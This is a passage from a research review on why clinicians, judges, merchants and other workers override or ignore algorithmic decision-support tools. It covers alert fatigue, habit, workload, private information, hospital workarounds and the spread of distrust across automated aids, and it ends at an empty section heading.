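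Workers may have shown some automation bias when the mandatory label appeared by mistake. They seemed more likely to investigate those calls, and the investigations led to services less often. But there were only 41 such calls, and neither result met the paper's threshold for statistical significance.

The working paper also compares the workers' decisions with what the tool would have done alone. If the tool had picked the same number of calls by score, it would have chosen 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others, a gap of 15 percentage points. The workers' rates after the launch were 62% and 53%, the same nine-point gap as before. The workers followed the score to a similar degree for both groups, so Fogliato and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to the other information that workers took into account. The workers' discretion therefore affected who was investigated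 in ways that an average error rate would not show, although the smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual overrides were right.

An agency can also decide in advance which information to keep out of the model and leave to its staff. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment at a different child-protection agency, which gave its algorithm only the family's history and left the current concerns to the workers. The workers and the algorithm complemented each other, and the researchers think this division of information may partly explain why. They suggest that giving an algorithm more data does not always help when a person makes the final decision.

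### Overrides in shops and warehouses

Users may also override a tool because it ignores something they have to care about. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied 19,417 item-store combinations across five stores of a supermarket chain, where software suggested order quantities and managers could change them. The managers consistently moved orders from busy days to earlier, quieter ones. How much they did so depended on features such as the item's shelf space and its case size relative to average demand.

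These changes made sense because the software did not account for the labour of unpacking and shelving goods, or for the extra sales from having more stock on the shelves. The managers seem to have improved on it by considering both. The researchers then wrote a rule that imitated the managers' adjustments, and it did better than the managers, spreading the work more evenly with about the same amount of stock. An override can therefore improve on the current tool and still be worse than a better version of the tool.

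A field experiment at a car parts retailer gave a less favourable result. The firm's tool flagged products for removal from particular stores, and its merchants could choose to keep them. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (2020), Kesavan and Kushwaha report that, for each of about 4,400 products, the firm followed the tool's recommendation in a random 15% or so of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest. The researchers could therefore measure what each choice earned, which ordinary override records do not allow.

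The merchants overrode 71.24% of the recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77% on average, according to the summary in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022). They did better than the tool on products whose sales were still growing, but worse on mature and declining products. This difference remained when Kesavan and Kushwaha changed their assumptions about the cost of holding stock and when they limited the effect of extreme values.

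Grand-Clément and Pauphilet see this as a sign that the merchants' information was most useful where the tool had little sales history. That fits the private-information account well, since a short history means a weak *x*. But it is an interpretation, because the experiment varied who made the decision, not how much the merchants or the tool knew. Merchants might have done badly on declining products for some other reason, such as reluctance to drop a familiar line.

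The direction of an override sometimes suggests the motive. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a study of Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box for each order. It lacked information on which items workers could fold or squash, so workers fit some orders into smaller boxes than it recommended. The study's hypothesis was that workers switched to larger boxes to avoid the effort of packing tightly.

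### Testing for information the model lacks

Comparing the accuracy of people and models can be a misleading test of whether people have private information. Alur and colleagues give a simple example in *Auditing for Human Expertise*. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two quantities and some random noise. A model uses the exact value of the first quantity but has no data on the second. An expert sees both but notes only whether each is positive or negative. The model can be much more accurate than the expert, yet the expert's forecast still contains information about the second quantity that no model could extract from the first.

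The question is therefore whether the person's decision helps to predict the outcome once *x* is known. Write *Y* for the outcome and *Ŷ* for the person's decision. If the person adds nothing, then

*Y* ⫫ *Ŷ* | *X*

which means that among cases with the same *x*, outcomes and decisions are unrelated. The researchers test this by swapping decisions between similar cases. For doctors who decide whether to admit patients, the procedure is as follows.

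1. Match the patients in pairs whose inputs to the model are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count the doctors' mistakes, meaning admitted patients who did not need it and discharged patients who did.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. On heads, swap the two patients' decisions but leave their outcomes alone.
4. Count the mistakes again, then repeat the coin tosses many times.
5. Find the share of these shuffled data sets that have as few mistakes as the real one (with ties settled at random).

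If the doctors had no information beyond *x*, they would be choosing which patient in a pair to admit by luck, and shuffling the decisions would make no difference on average. If the real decisions beat almost every shuffled version, the doctors must have used other information.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. They counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or had to come back to hospital in that time. The doctors admitted 86% of patients, and 55% of their decisions were correct by this standard. Admitting everyone with a Glasgow-Blatchford Score above 1 would have been correct for 60% of patients and caught 98% of those who needed care, compared with the doctors'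 99%.

The test nevertheless found strong evidence that the doctors were using extra information. The researchers formed 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs. In 956 pairs, a swap would have changed nothing, because the doctors had made the same decision for both patients or both patients had the same outcome. In 42 of the other 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent home the one who didn't. If they had been guessing, the split should have been close to 22 each. With only 100 pairs, the split was five to one, but that was too few pairs to be sure.

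The result shows that the information exists, but not how useful it is, and it comes from a small share of the pairs. Because *x* contains only nine inputs, which the score rounds to a few levels, a model with access to the whole patient record might have captured some of that information. The data are ordinary admission decisions, with no record of who looked at the score and rejected its advice. A researcher could use the same method to study overrides more directly by taking the model's own output as *x*.

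The test also assumes that decisions don't change outcomes. If admitting a patient prevented a death, a good decision would look like a mistake. This is less of a problem here because a different specialist usually decided on urgent treatment and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back. It would be a serious problem for a sepsis alert, whose purpose is to prevent the outcome the model predicts.

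Exact matches become scarce as the number of inputs grows. Even with nine inputs, a sample of 2,893 of these patients fell into 669 groups with identical values, most of them containing only a handful of people. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, get round this by grouping patients whom no model of a chosen type can tell apart. Formally, a group *S* qualifies if

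|Cov( *f*(*X*), *Y* | *X* ∈ *S* )| ≤ α

for every model *f* of that type, where α is a small number. Within such a group the models' predictions are almost unrelated to the outcome, so if the doctors' decisions are related to it, they contain something the models lack.

The method also gives a minimum size for the benefit. Within each group, the researchers predict the outcome from the doctor's decision alone. They prove that the squared error of this prediction is lower than that of any model of the chosen type by at least 4·Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2α. If the covariance in a group is 0.1 and α is close to zero, the error is lower by at least about 0.04. For the bleeding patients, they chose simple decision trees with up to three levels of questions, which sorted the patients into only seven groups. The doctors' decisions still added information, but a more powerful type of model might leave less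 for them to add.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, found that algorithms often beat people on average, but that human judgement still improved predictions for particular cases. Their method can identify groups of these cases in advance, so a hospital could use it to ask for a doctor's opinion only where that would improve the prediction.

### Irrelevant cues

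The main objection to this view is that people also act on things that have no bearing on the case. Alur and colleagues mention in *Auditing for Human Expertise* that judges in Louisiana gave longer juvenile sentences after unexpected losses by the state university's football team, which is information that no sentencing model would include. The same person's overrides can reflect both useful knowledge and irrelevant influences like this, so a positive result on the swapping test does not mean that her overrides do more good than harm.

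People can also give real information the wrong weight. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, cites research by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable and too little when their insight was less valuable. In terms of the odds above, a user might treat a fact that is twice as likely when the tool is wrong as if it were ten times as likely. One remedy is to ask people for the information itself and let the model weigh it. *You Know What You Will Like* describes work by Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that this can be better than asking for a complete forecast.

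Even a perfectly rational user can keep overriding a good tool if she gets feedback on only some decisions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a doctor makes a decision such as whether to take a biopsy, and finds out whether the machine was right only if she takes one. In some situations in the model, she never learns how accurate the machine is and never entirely stops overruling it.

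Overrides can do further damage when decisions come in sequence. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet model a person who follows the algorithm's plan at some steps and her usual practice at others. They prove that even rare departures from the plan can make the result far worse than following either the plan or her usual practice throughout, because an early step may only make sense if the later ones follow. They also construct cases in which the mixture does better than both. The person in their model has no private information, so the result depends on the structure of the task rather than on how good her judgement is.

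Whether overrides add more knowledge than noise has to be measured for each tool and each kind of case. Judged only on the overall loss of 5.77% in the car-parts experiment, the merchants should have had no say, but the firm would then have lost their better decisions on growing products. A rule that let them override the tool only for those products would have suited the results better than full discretion or none.

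## The view that overrides come from workload, workflow and incentives

People may also override a tool without forming any opinion of its recommendation. Both views so far assume that the user has formed one, either because she doubts the tool or because she knows something about the case. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. One described opening a patient's chart with a specific goal and getting an alert about the resuscitation plan, which was not a priority right then. Dismissing that alert would count as an override even if the alert was correct and the doctor did not doubt it.

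Reading and thinking about an output takes effort. Roughly speaking, the effort is worthwhile for the user only if

*p* × *b* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that considering the output will improve the decision, *b* is how much the user stands to gain from a better decision, and *c* is the burden on her time and attention. A long queue of patients raises *c*. If the benefit goes to another department, *b* is small. Even an accurate reminder can have a *p* close to zero, because the user may already have planned to do what it recommends. In all of these cases, she can sensibly skip the output of a model she believes is accurate.

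Dutch family doctors gave reasons of this kind in a survey by Medlock, Eslami and colleagues (2017), *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?* The 28 respondents chose which of 20 proposed reminders about older patients they would switch on. Their most common reason for declining one, given 60% of the time, was that they could easily recognise when a patient needed the treatment. They cited interruption in about 30% of refusals, and said that decision support is frequently wrong in only 7%. The doctors had not yet used the system, so their answers were predictions. They also chose pop-ups more often than less intrusive formats such as a task list, so they seem to have accepted interruptions they considered worthwhile.

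### Alert fatigue

Alert fatigue is a decline in users' response to warnings after they have received many, most of them unhelpful. One possible mechanism is overload, in which so many alerts arrive that the user lacks the time or concentration to pick out the important ones. Another is learned irrelevance, in which the user finds that an alert is rarely useful and stops reading it, even on a quiet day. Overload should ease if the user gets fewer alerts or has less other work, but learned irrelevance should continue until the alerts become more useful.

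Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 family doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received almost 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings. The researchers could not check over a million alerts by hand, so they used repetition as a sign that an alert was uninformative, counting an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient that year.

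Clinicians' likelihood of accepting a given reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. Repeats made up about a quarter of the typical clinician's reminders and nearly a third of the drug warnings.

An effect of that size could make extra reminders counterproductive. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 25% of them accepts 0.75 per visit. If she received five, and each extra reminder cut her acceptance rate by a relative 30%, she would accept about 12%, or only 0.61 per visit. This is only an illustration, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not add reminders to anyone's screen. They also found that clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more of their reminders, which is the opposite of what we would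 expect from simple overload. Perhaps some unmeasured feature of their patients explains this.

Ancker and colleagues found that the amount of work clinicians did made no detectable difference. This seems to count against the workload view, but they measured work by patients and visits per year, so a part-time doctor who rushes through crowded clinics counts as doing less work than a full-time colleague with time to spare. They had no data on time pressure or interruptions during a visit.

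Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians respond less to a new alert simply because they get used to it. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and an earlier study the researchers cite did find a decline. Doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

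The figures on repeated reminders are consistent with both learned irrelevance and sound judgement. Clinicians who overrode the first reminder about a patient overrode 87.9% of the later ones, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted the first. They may have stopped reading the reminders, but a doctor with a good reason to override a reminder may still have that reason when it appears again. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) describes the same difficulty with alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes affect how they process the drugs. Each additional alert made an override more likely, but the patient's earlier use of the drug also had a large influence, and a doctor has less reason to change a prescription that the patient already tolerates well.

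### Dismissal as a habit

Baysari and colleagues, who observed and interviewed hospital doctors, argued that dismissing alerts can become a habit. On this account, the doctor closes the pop-up automatically when it appears, without thinking much about its content or making a new decision about whether to trust the tool.

Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, tested the idea using records from a hospital campus in Singapore. An alert appeared when a patient had had a urinary catheter for a long time and was at risk of infection. The doctor could order its removal, give a reason for keeping it or dismiss the alert. A dismissed alert came back the next time a doctor opened the patient's record.

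The 1,152 doctors dismissed 91.2% of 66,049 alerts. They dismissed 72.5% of all alerts in under three seconds and 13.2% in under one second, which is hardly enough time to read the text. Average response time fell from 5.9 seconds at a doctor's first alert to 2.4 seconds at the 60th. Interns and senior specialists had similar response times.

Wang and colleagues gave each doctor a habit strength *H*, which started at zero and changed after every alert:

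*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ + α(*a*ₜ − *H*ₜ)

Here *a*ₜ is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and α sets how quickly the habit forms. With α = 0.1, a doctor who dismisses 20 alerts in a row reaches a habit strength of about 0.88. Acting on the next alert does little to break the habit, since it lowers the strength only to 0.79 and five more dismissals bring it back to about 0.88.

Unlike the trust rule that Pelta and colleagues simulated, this formula depends only on the doctor's own actions, not on whether the recommendation was good. A doctor could therefore develop a habit of overriding an accurate alert, or keep overriding a bad alert out of habit after the hospital had improved it.

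Wang and colleagues compared each doctor with themselves over time and found that an increase of one standard deviation in habit strength raised the odds of another dismissal by about 64% to 81%. The habit account predicts this, but the measure of habit strength, *H*, is a weighted average of past dismissals, so anything that leads a doctor to keep dismissing alerts will raise it. For example, if a patient needs a catheter for weeks, a doctor who keeps dismissing the alert will look increasingly habitual, even if she has thought about the catheter and decided to leave it in.

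Incentives could also produce the pattern. A doctor who answered the alert would stop it from returning, but the patient's other doctors would share the benefit. Dismissing it took only a couple of seconds. The average patient set off more than 30 alerts during a stay.

The interviews by Newton and colleagues support the habit account but also show why speed is an imperfect measure of habit. One doctor called dismissing alerts "mindless", and others described clicking through them automatically. Some paid more attention for a while after making a mistake or changing roles, then slipped back into the habit. But many believed they could recognise an alert from its title or layout without reading it all, and some found that even an alert they closed quickly could be a useful prompt.

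New doctors also copied their colleagues. One had watched others complain about alerts and go "Click, click, click." A doctor who learns to dismiss alerts this way can have a high override rate before she has seen the tool fail. It would then be hard to attribute her overrides to her own loss of trust, although they could reflect her colleagues' bad experiences.

### Hours into a shift

Workload changes within a day, while a tool's accuracy and a user's general opinion of it probably change more slowly, so if overrides increased during a shift, that would be good evidence for the workload view. The closest recent evidence concerns whether doctors opened a tool at all. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, summarises a *Nature Medicine* study of SHAKED, a decision-support system for emergency departments that runs on several large language models. For four weeks,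 doctors in one emergency unit had access to it while a parallel unit worked as usual. The two units treated 1,138 patients.

Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but according to Yesil, a doctor's odds of opening the software fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. A doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

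Use also fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. Yesil blames shift fatigue, but fatigue within a shift does not easily explain a decline over several weeks, because doctors start each shift afresh. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have found that the software did little for them. The average patient stay was 4.9 hours in both units, and a 9.4-minute reduction in consultation cycles was not statistically significant. Even the hourly decline could have other causes, such as a different mix of patients later in the shift.

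Doctors cut back more in some cases than in others. Their odds of using the software were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they saved their effort for cases in which they expected the most help. Such selective use would also distort an override rate, because if tired doctors open a tool only when they expect to follow it, the rate falls while the tool affects fewer decisions.

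Newton and colleagues' interviewees also described more alert fatigue late at night, on after-hours shifts and at the end of a shift. Some also reported it at the very beginning of a shift, when they didn't yet know enough about their patients to respond to alerts. So even a clear link between overrides and time of day would not always be due to tiredness.

### Workarounds and what causes them

Workarounds are common when a tool does not fit the job. The most detailed account of them is about barcode scanning, a simpler tool than a predictive model. In many hospitals, nurses scan a barcode on the patient's wristband and another on the drug, and the computer warns them if the scans do not match the doctor's order. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give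 drugs, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings and analysed the system's logs, and found 15 types of workaround and 31 types of cause.

Many of the causes were unrelated to the accuracy of the warnings. Some patients had chewed or soaked their wristbands, and others were asleep and the nurse did not want to wake them. Labels were smudged, batteries ran down and wireless connections dropped. Some computer carts were too big for the patient's room, so nurses left them in the corridor, where they could not see a warning on the screen.

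Other workarounds happen because the software's options don't match the work. In one example from the logs, the pharmacy had sent two 20 mg tablets, but the scanner would accept only the barcode of a single 40 mg tablet. The nurse had the right dose but had to override the system to give it. Extra data entry can also lead to workarounds. A nurse who gives only part of a dose has to take further steps to change the order, so some nurses recorded the full dose instead.

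Advice can also come after someone has made the decision. Junior doctors told Newton and colleagues that they clicked through alerts about drugs that a senior colleague had told them to prescribe. "Someone's told you to chart that med, so you just do it," one explained. The alert went to the junior doctor, who had little authority to act on it. A better model would not solve this problem, but showing the alert to the senior doctor earlier might.

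Koppel and colleagues counted an override when a nurse recorded giving a drug without a confirming scan. This happened in 10.3% of about 308,000 drug administrations at four of the hospitals in December 2005. The figure for the patient identity check was 4.2%. As the table shows, many workarounds would not be counted in either percentage.

| Workaround | What the log would show |
|---|---|
| Giving a drug without scanning the patient's damaged wristband | An override |
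| Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode from a doorframe or a nurse's belt ring | A normal scan |
| Scanning one packet several times instead of scanning each packet | Normal scans for a full dose |
| Giving part of a dose and recording all of it | A full dose |
| Turning off the scanner's audible alarm | Perhaps a warning, but not that the nurse could not hear it |

A hospital that tried to reduce its override rate by making overrides difficult might therefore push nurses from the first row to the second. The rate would fall, but a nurse carrying several copied barcodes could scan the wrong one and give a drug to the wrong patient. The log would then show a confirmation, which would be worse than no record because it would look as if the safety check had worked.

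Users can also work around tools that calculate a dose or a risk by entering false data. If a prescribing system warns that a dose is too high for the patient's weight, a doctor can make the warning disappear by entering a higher weight. No override is recorded, and the false weight may affect later calculations. Direct observation can catch workarounds that cannot be detected from override logs. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020) describes a study in four Dutch hospitals in which researchers observed nurses without telling them what behaviour was being studied.

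### Judges who ignored a sentencing tool

Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, found evidence that judges in Pennsylvania resisted a decision-support tool because of ordinary problems with usefulness and workflow. There was also some evidence, though less, that they resisted it because it threatened their autonomy, a common explanation for why professionals resist such tools.

In July 2020, Pennsylvania introduced a tool that uses facts such as age and previous convictions to estimate a person's risk of being convicted again within three years of release. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission decided not to show judges the risk score. If the risk is low or high, the sentencing form shows "Additional Information", a recommendation to learn more about the defendant, typically by ordering a background report. Otherwise, the form shows "NA".

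Pruss interviewed 15 judges from five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall a case where it affected their decision to order a report. The commission's analysis found no change in how often judges ordered reports after the tool was introduced.

Most often, judges did not find the tool useful. Some already ordered a report for every trial case, others almost never did, and neither group wanted to change. Nearly half considered the reports themselves unhelpful, because in many counties they contained little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. Several judges did not know where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe the county used such a tool and called a supervising judge during the interview to check.

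Following the advice also caused problems for defendants and probation departments. A report could take 60 days or longer, and some defendants would spend that time in jail. Probation departments would have to prepare more reports without more money. A judge could think the risk estimate was accurate and still decide that a report was not worth the delay.

Many judges valued their independence. One said at the start of the conversation that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." About half worried that the tool ignored the defendant's humanity, and some thought it was biased or inferior to an experienced judge. But these concerns usually came up later, when Pruss asked about them, and most judges said they followed the state's sentencing guidelines, which also limit their discretion. Even some strong supporters of other risk tools ignored this one, which neither distrust of algorithms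 nor a wish for autonomy explains very well.

These were the judges' own explanations, and only 17% of those Pruss approached took part. Some may have found it easier to call the tool useless than to admit they didn't know how it worked. But Pruss thinks judges interested in such tools were overrepresented in the sample, which would make their lack of use more striking.

An override rate based on these judges' decisions would be close to meaningless, because a judge can agree with or depart from a label without reading the form. A judge who orders a report in every case agrees with every "Additional Information" label, while one who never orders reports departs from all of them.

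Pruss also discusses research by Brayne and Christin on police officers and legal professionals who feared that predictive software would be used to monitor their performance. Some stalled, while others manipulated the data to make the system useless. Manipulating the data can make the model's predictions worse without leaving any overrides in the log.

### Responsibility and blame

Users may also consider who will be blamed for a mistake. Following the tool is safer if their employer blames them for departing from it, even when they have doubts, but they have a reason to override more if the employer blames them for accepting a bad recommendation. Their decisions can therefore change even if their opinion of the tool stays the same.

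Newton and colleagues found that responsibility affected how closely doctors read alerts. One doctor was always grateful for alerts about medicines for patients going home, because a mistake could be disastrous and "it is on you legally". When an alert went to a whole team, doctors tended to give it low priority because they expected someone else to deal with it. In the rule above, *b* was larger when the doctor was personally responsible. Requiring a reason for an override also led some doctors to at least skim the alert.

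Recent research suggests that many clinicians are unsure of their responsibilities when AI tools make errors. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty when they used AI tools. Wells and Park (2026), in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute critical of the industry, argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse who cannot find anyone able to override the AI system that sets her shifts. Susan is a composite of nurses' experiences, so her story cannot show how common the problem is.

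Surveys of nurses also link overrides to working conditions. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (2026), about a third of respondents belonged to a group the researchers called algorithm-averse. These nurses reported more alert fatigue, mental workload, sleep disturbance and moral distress (the strain of being unable to do what one believes is right). They also reported less psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being punished or embarrassed. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* (2026), a survey at nine emergency departments in Shanghai, linked both factors in its title to nurses' intention to use an AI triage system.

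Both surveys measured what nurses intended to do, so they cannot show that exhausted or worried nurses override more alerts. The direction of cause is also unclear, because stress may make nurses more inclined to override a tool, but using a tool they think is bad may also add to their stress.

### How poor accuracy creates workload

Frequent false alarms can both add to workload and reduce trust. Staff have to check patients who are well, which leaves less time for other work and for the next alert, and they have more reason to expect that alert to be false. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026), a review of research on sensors that patients wear in hospital, describes this pattern. Of 48 studies that examined alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects. Frequent false or unhelpful alerts interrupted staff and added to their work, and some staff responded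 by ignoring or disabling the alarms.

After many irrelevant alerts, some doctors interviewed by Newton and colleagues went from being irritated by particular alerts to distrusting alerts more widely. One was "suspicious of alerts in general" and another described a sense of mistrust in the system. A count of these doctors' overrides could not show whether workload or lost trust led to them, because the irrelevant alerts had caused both.

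Comparing quiet and busy periods can help to separate the effect of workload from other causes, as long as the alerts are equally accurate in both. If doctors override the same kind of alert as often in quiet periods as in busy ones, low trust, habit or good judgement is a better explanation than workload. Yearly totals, such as those Ancker and colleagues used, are too coarse for this comparison.

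A fall in the override rate after a hospital removes bad alerts does not by itself show that staff are paying more attention to the rest. Ancker and colleagues mention a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital dropped irrelevant warnings about drug interactions. The pharmacists may have started to pay more attention to the remaining warnings, as both overload and learned irrelevance would predict, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had overridden 930 of 1,000 warnings, and that the hospital removed 500 warnings that they always overrode. They would then override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

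## Whether distrust stays with the outputs that failed

A doctor who follows a system's warnings about doses but dismisses its warnings about drug interactions may have lost trust only in the kind of output that failed. When distrust is selective in this way, a hospital can fix or remove the part that fails and keep the benefit of the rest. Trust can also be system-wide, meaning that the doctor treats several tools or functions as one, so bad interaction warnings make her doubt the dose warnings too. One bad alert can then lead staff to ignore good ones.

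A mix of followed and overridden outputs is weak evidence of selective distrust, because every explanation predicts such a mix. The explanations differ in where and when they predict overrides.

| Explanation | Where overrides should rise | What they should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Selective loss of trust | Only the kind of output that failed | Failures of that kind that the user has seen |
| System-wide distrust | All kinds of output | Any failure the user has seen |
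| Fatigue or workload | All kinds of output | Hours on shift, queue length, number of recent alerts |
| Private information | Particular cases | Facts about the case that the tool lacks |

The patterns can overlap. A doctor who has learned that one type of alert is rarely useful may stop reading it, which looks much like selective distrust. Overrides based on private information can also be concentrated in one type of advice. If a tool has no data on blood thinners, doctors will often have good reason to override its advice on bleeding but little reason to override its other advice.

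The best sign of selective distrust would be that a user, after seeing one kind of output fail, starts to override correct outputs of that kind but treats other kinds as before.

### One faulty gauge among several

Researchers have tested for selective distrust by giving people several automated aids and making one of them unreliable. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes early studies by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems. When one subsystem sometimes failed, people could lose trust in it without losing trust in the other two. In most later experiments, people who lost trust in the unreliable aid also lost trust in the others.

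In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 people watched two gauges for faults while doing a tracking task that simulated flying a drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, which was 100%, 85% or 75% reliable depending on the condition, according to *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016). Participants seemed to judge the two aids as a single system, so a faulty aid also lowered their trust in an accurate one.

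A faulty aid makes up half of a system with only two gauges, so Rice and Geels (2010) used four, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one. They also removed the tracking task and had the faulty aid miss problems instead of raising false alarms. Participants still trusted the accurate aids less. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges, with aids that were 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' performance, but how often they agreed with the aids still largely followed the system-wide pattern.

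Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges in *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013). Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice (2013) describe the same design in *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task*. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. Both misses and false alarms by the faulty aid changed how people responded to the accurate ones. False alarms had the larger effect, making people less willing to act on the accurate aids' warnings or rely on their silence.

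Lopez and colleagues call this effect a "pull-down", in which trust in the accurate aids falls, but by less than trust in the faulty one. Its possible size can be roughly estimated by assuming that people judge every aid by the average reliability of the system. They would then treat a perfect aid as 87.5% reliable when it was paired with a 75% reliable one. With eight aids, one of them 70% reliable and the rest perfect, the average is about 96%, so the pull-down should be much weaker. However, a memorable failure may reduce trust more than averaging predicts.

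Rice was an author of all these gauge studies, but other researchers have found the pull-down effect with simulated drones. Lopez and colleagues note that the effect can slow people down, worsen their performance and lead them to check reliable aids unnecessarily.

Trusting the other aids less was a mistake in these experiments, because they stayed accurate when one aid was faulty. But in real tools, one failure can be evidence that other outputs are wrong too. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries corrupted many families' scores, so a worker who noticed one bad score would have had good reason to doubt others.

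Rice and colleagues also found that distrust can spread from one device to others even in imagined scenarios. In one online survey of 94 people, some read that the oxygen masks on their flight had dropped by mistake. In another, with 120 people, some read that the low-fuel light in their rental car had come on when the tank was almost full. Those who read about a failure reported less trust in the failed device, and in others such as the autopilot or the antilock brakes, than those who read about a trip without one.

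These answers do not show what people would do with devices they had used themselves. Some of the spread of distrust may have been reasonable, because a passenger could take the oxygen-mask failure as a sign of poor maintenance. How negatively people said they felt about automation failures explained about a fifth of the variation in how much trust they lost in the other devices. Age, gender and familiarity with automation did not predict the loss.

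### Users who kept the parts separate

Experienced fighter pilots showed no significant pull-down in a US Air Force experiment, Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen pilots each flew six missions in a cockpit simulator while monitoring four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, which *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems* (Mator and Piper) describes as lagging behind in formation before correcting itself. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack an important target and rated their trust in the drones.

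The result is encouraging, but 13 people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The choice of drone was also a poor test of system-wide distrust. A pilot who trusted all four drones less after an error would still choose one of the three that had worked, so only the ratings could reveal a general decline. If a pilot did not report the error within 20 seconds, a controller pointed it out over the headset. This clear feedback may have helped pilots judge each drone separately, whatever their expertise.

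Lopez and colleagues tested a way to make the parts of a system easier to tell apart. In their experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. For the next 48, the living-room lights worked only 60% of the time.

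| | One voice, before and after | Four voices, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the living-room automation (0–100) | 47, then 21 | 45, then 24 |
| Average trust in the other rooms' automation | 46, then 65 | 45, then 42 |
| Use of the living-room automation | 35%, then 28% | 35%, then 22% |
| Average use of the other rooms' automation | 34%, then 51% | 36%, then 35% |

With four voices, trust fell significantly only for the living room. With one voice, it fell for the living room and rose for the other rooms. Lopez and colleagues take the rise as a sign of system-wide trust, because a failure in one room changed ratings of the others. But distrust spreading from the living room would have lowered those ratings. The other rooms may have looked better by comparison, or participants may have been correcting ratings that were far too low for automation that had never failed. The number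 of voices did not significantly affect how people used the automation.

Participants also rarely overrode the assistants. On average, they set a light by hand after handing it to an assistant in 9% of trials before the fault and 6% after it. They asked the living-room automation to do the job somewhat less often once it became unreliable, but an override log would not have recorded that change.

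Selective trust also occurs at work. *Understanding Is Key* describes a survey of railway signallers who use software that sets routes for trains. They all agreed that it performs well when trains run normally and strongly disagreed that it works well during disruption. Their overall trust was neutral, so a single rating would have hidden this difference. A log of their interventions could also mislead. Signallers are busiest during disruption, so taking manual control at those times would look like an effect of workload even if selective distrust was the cause.

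### What seems to help

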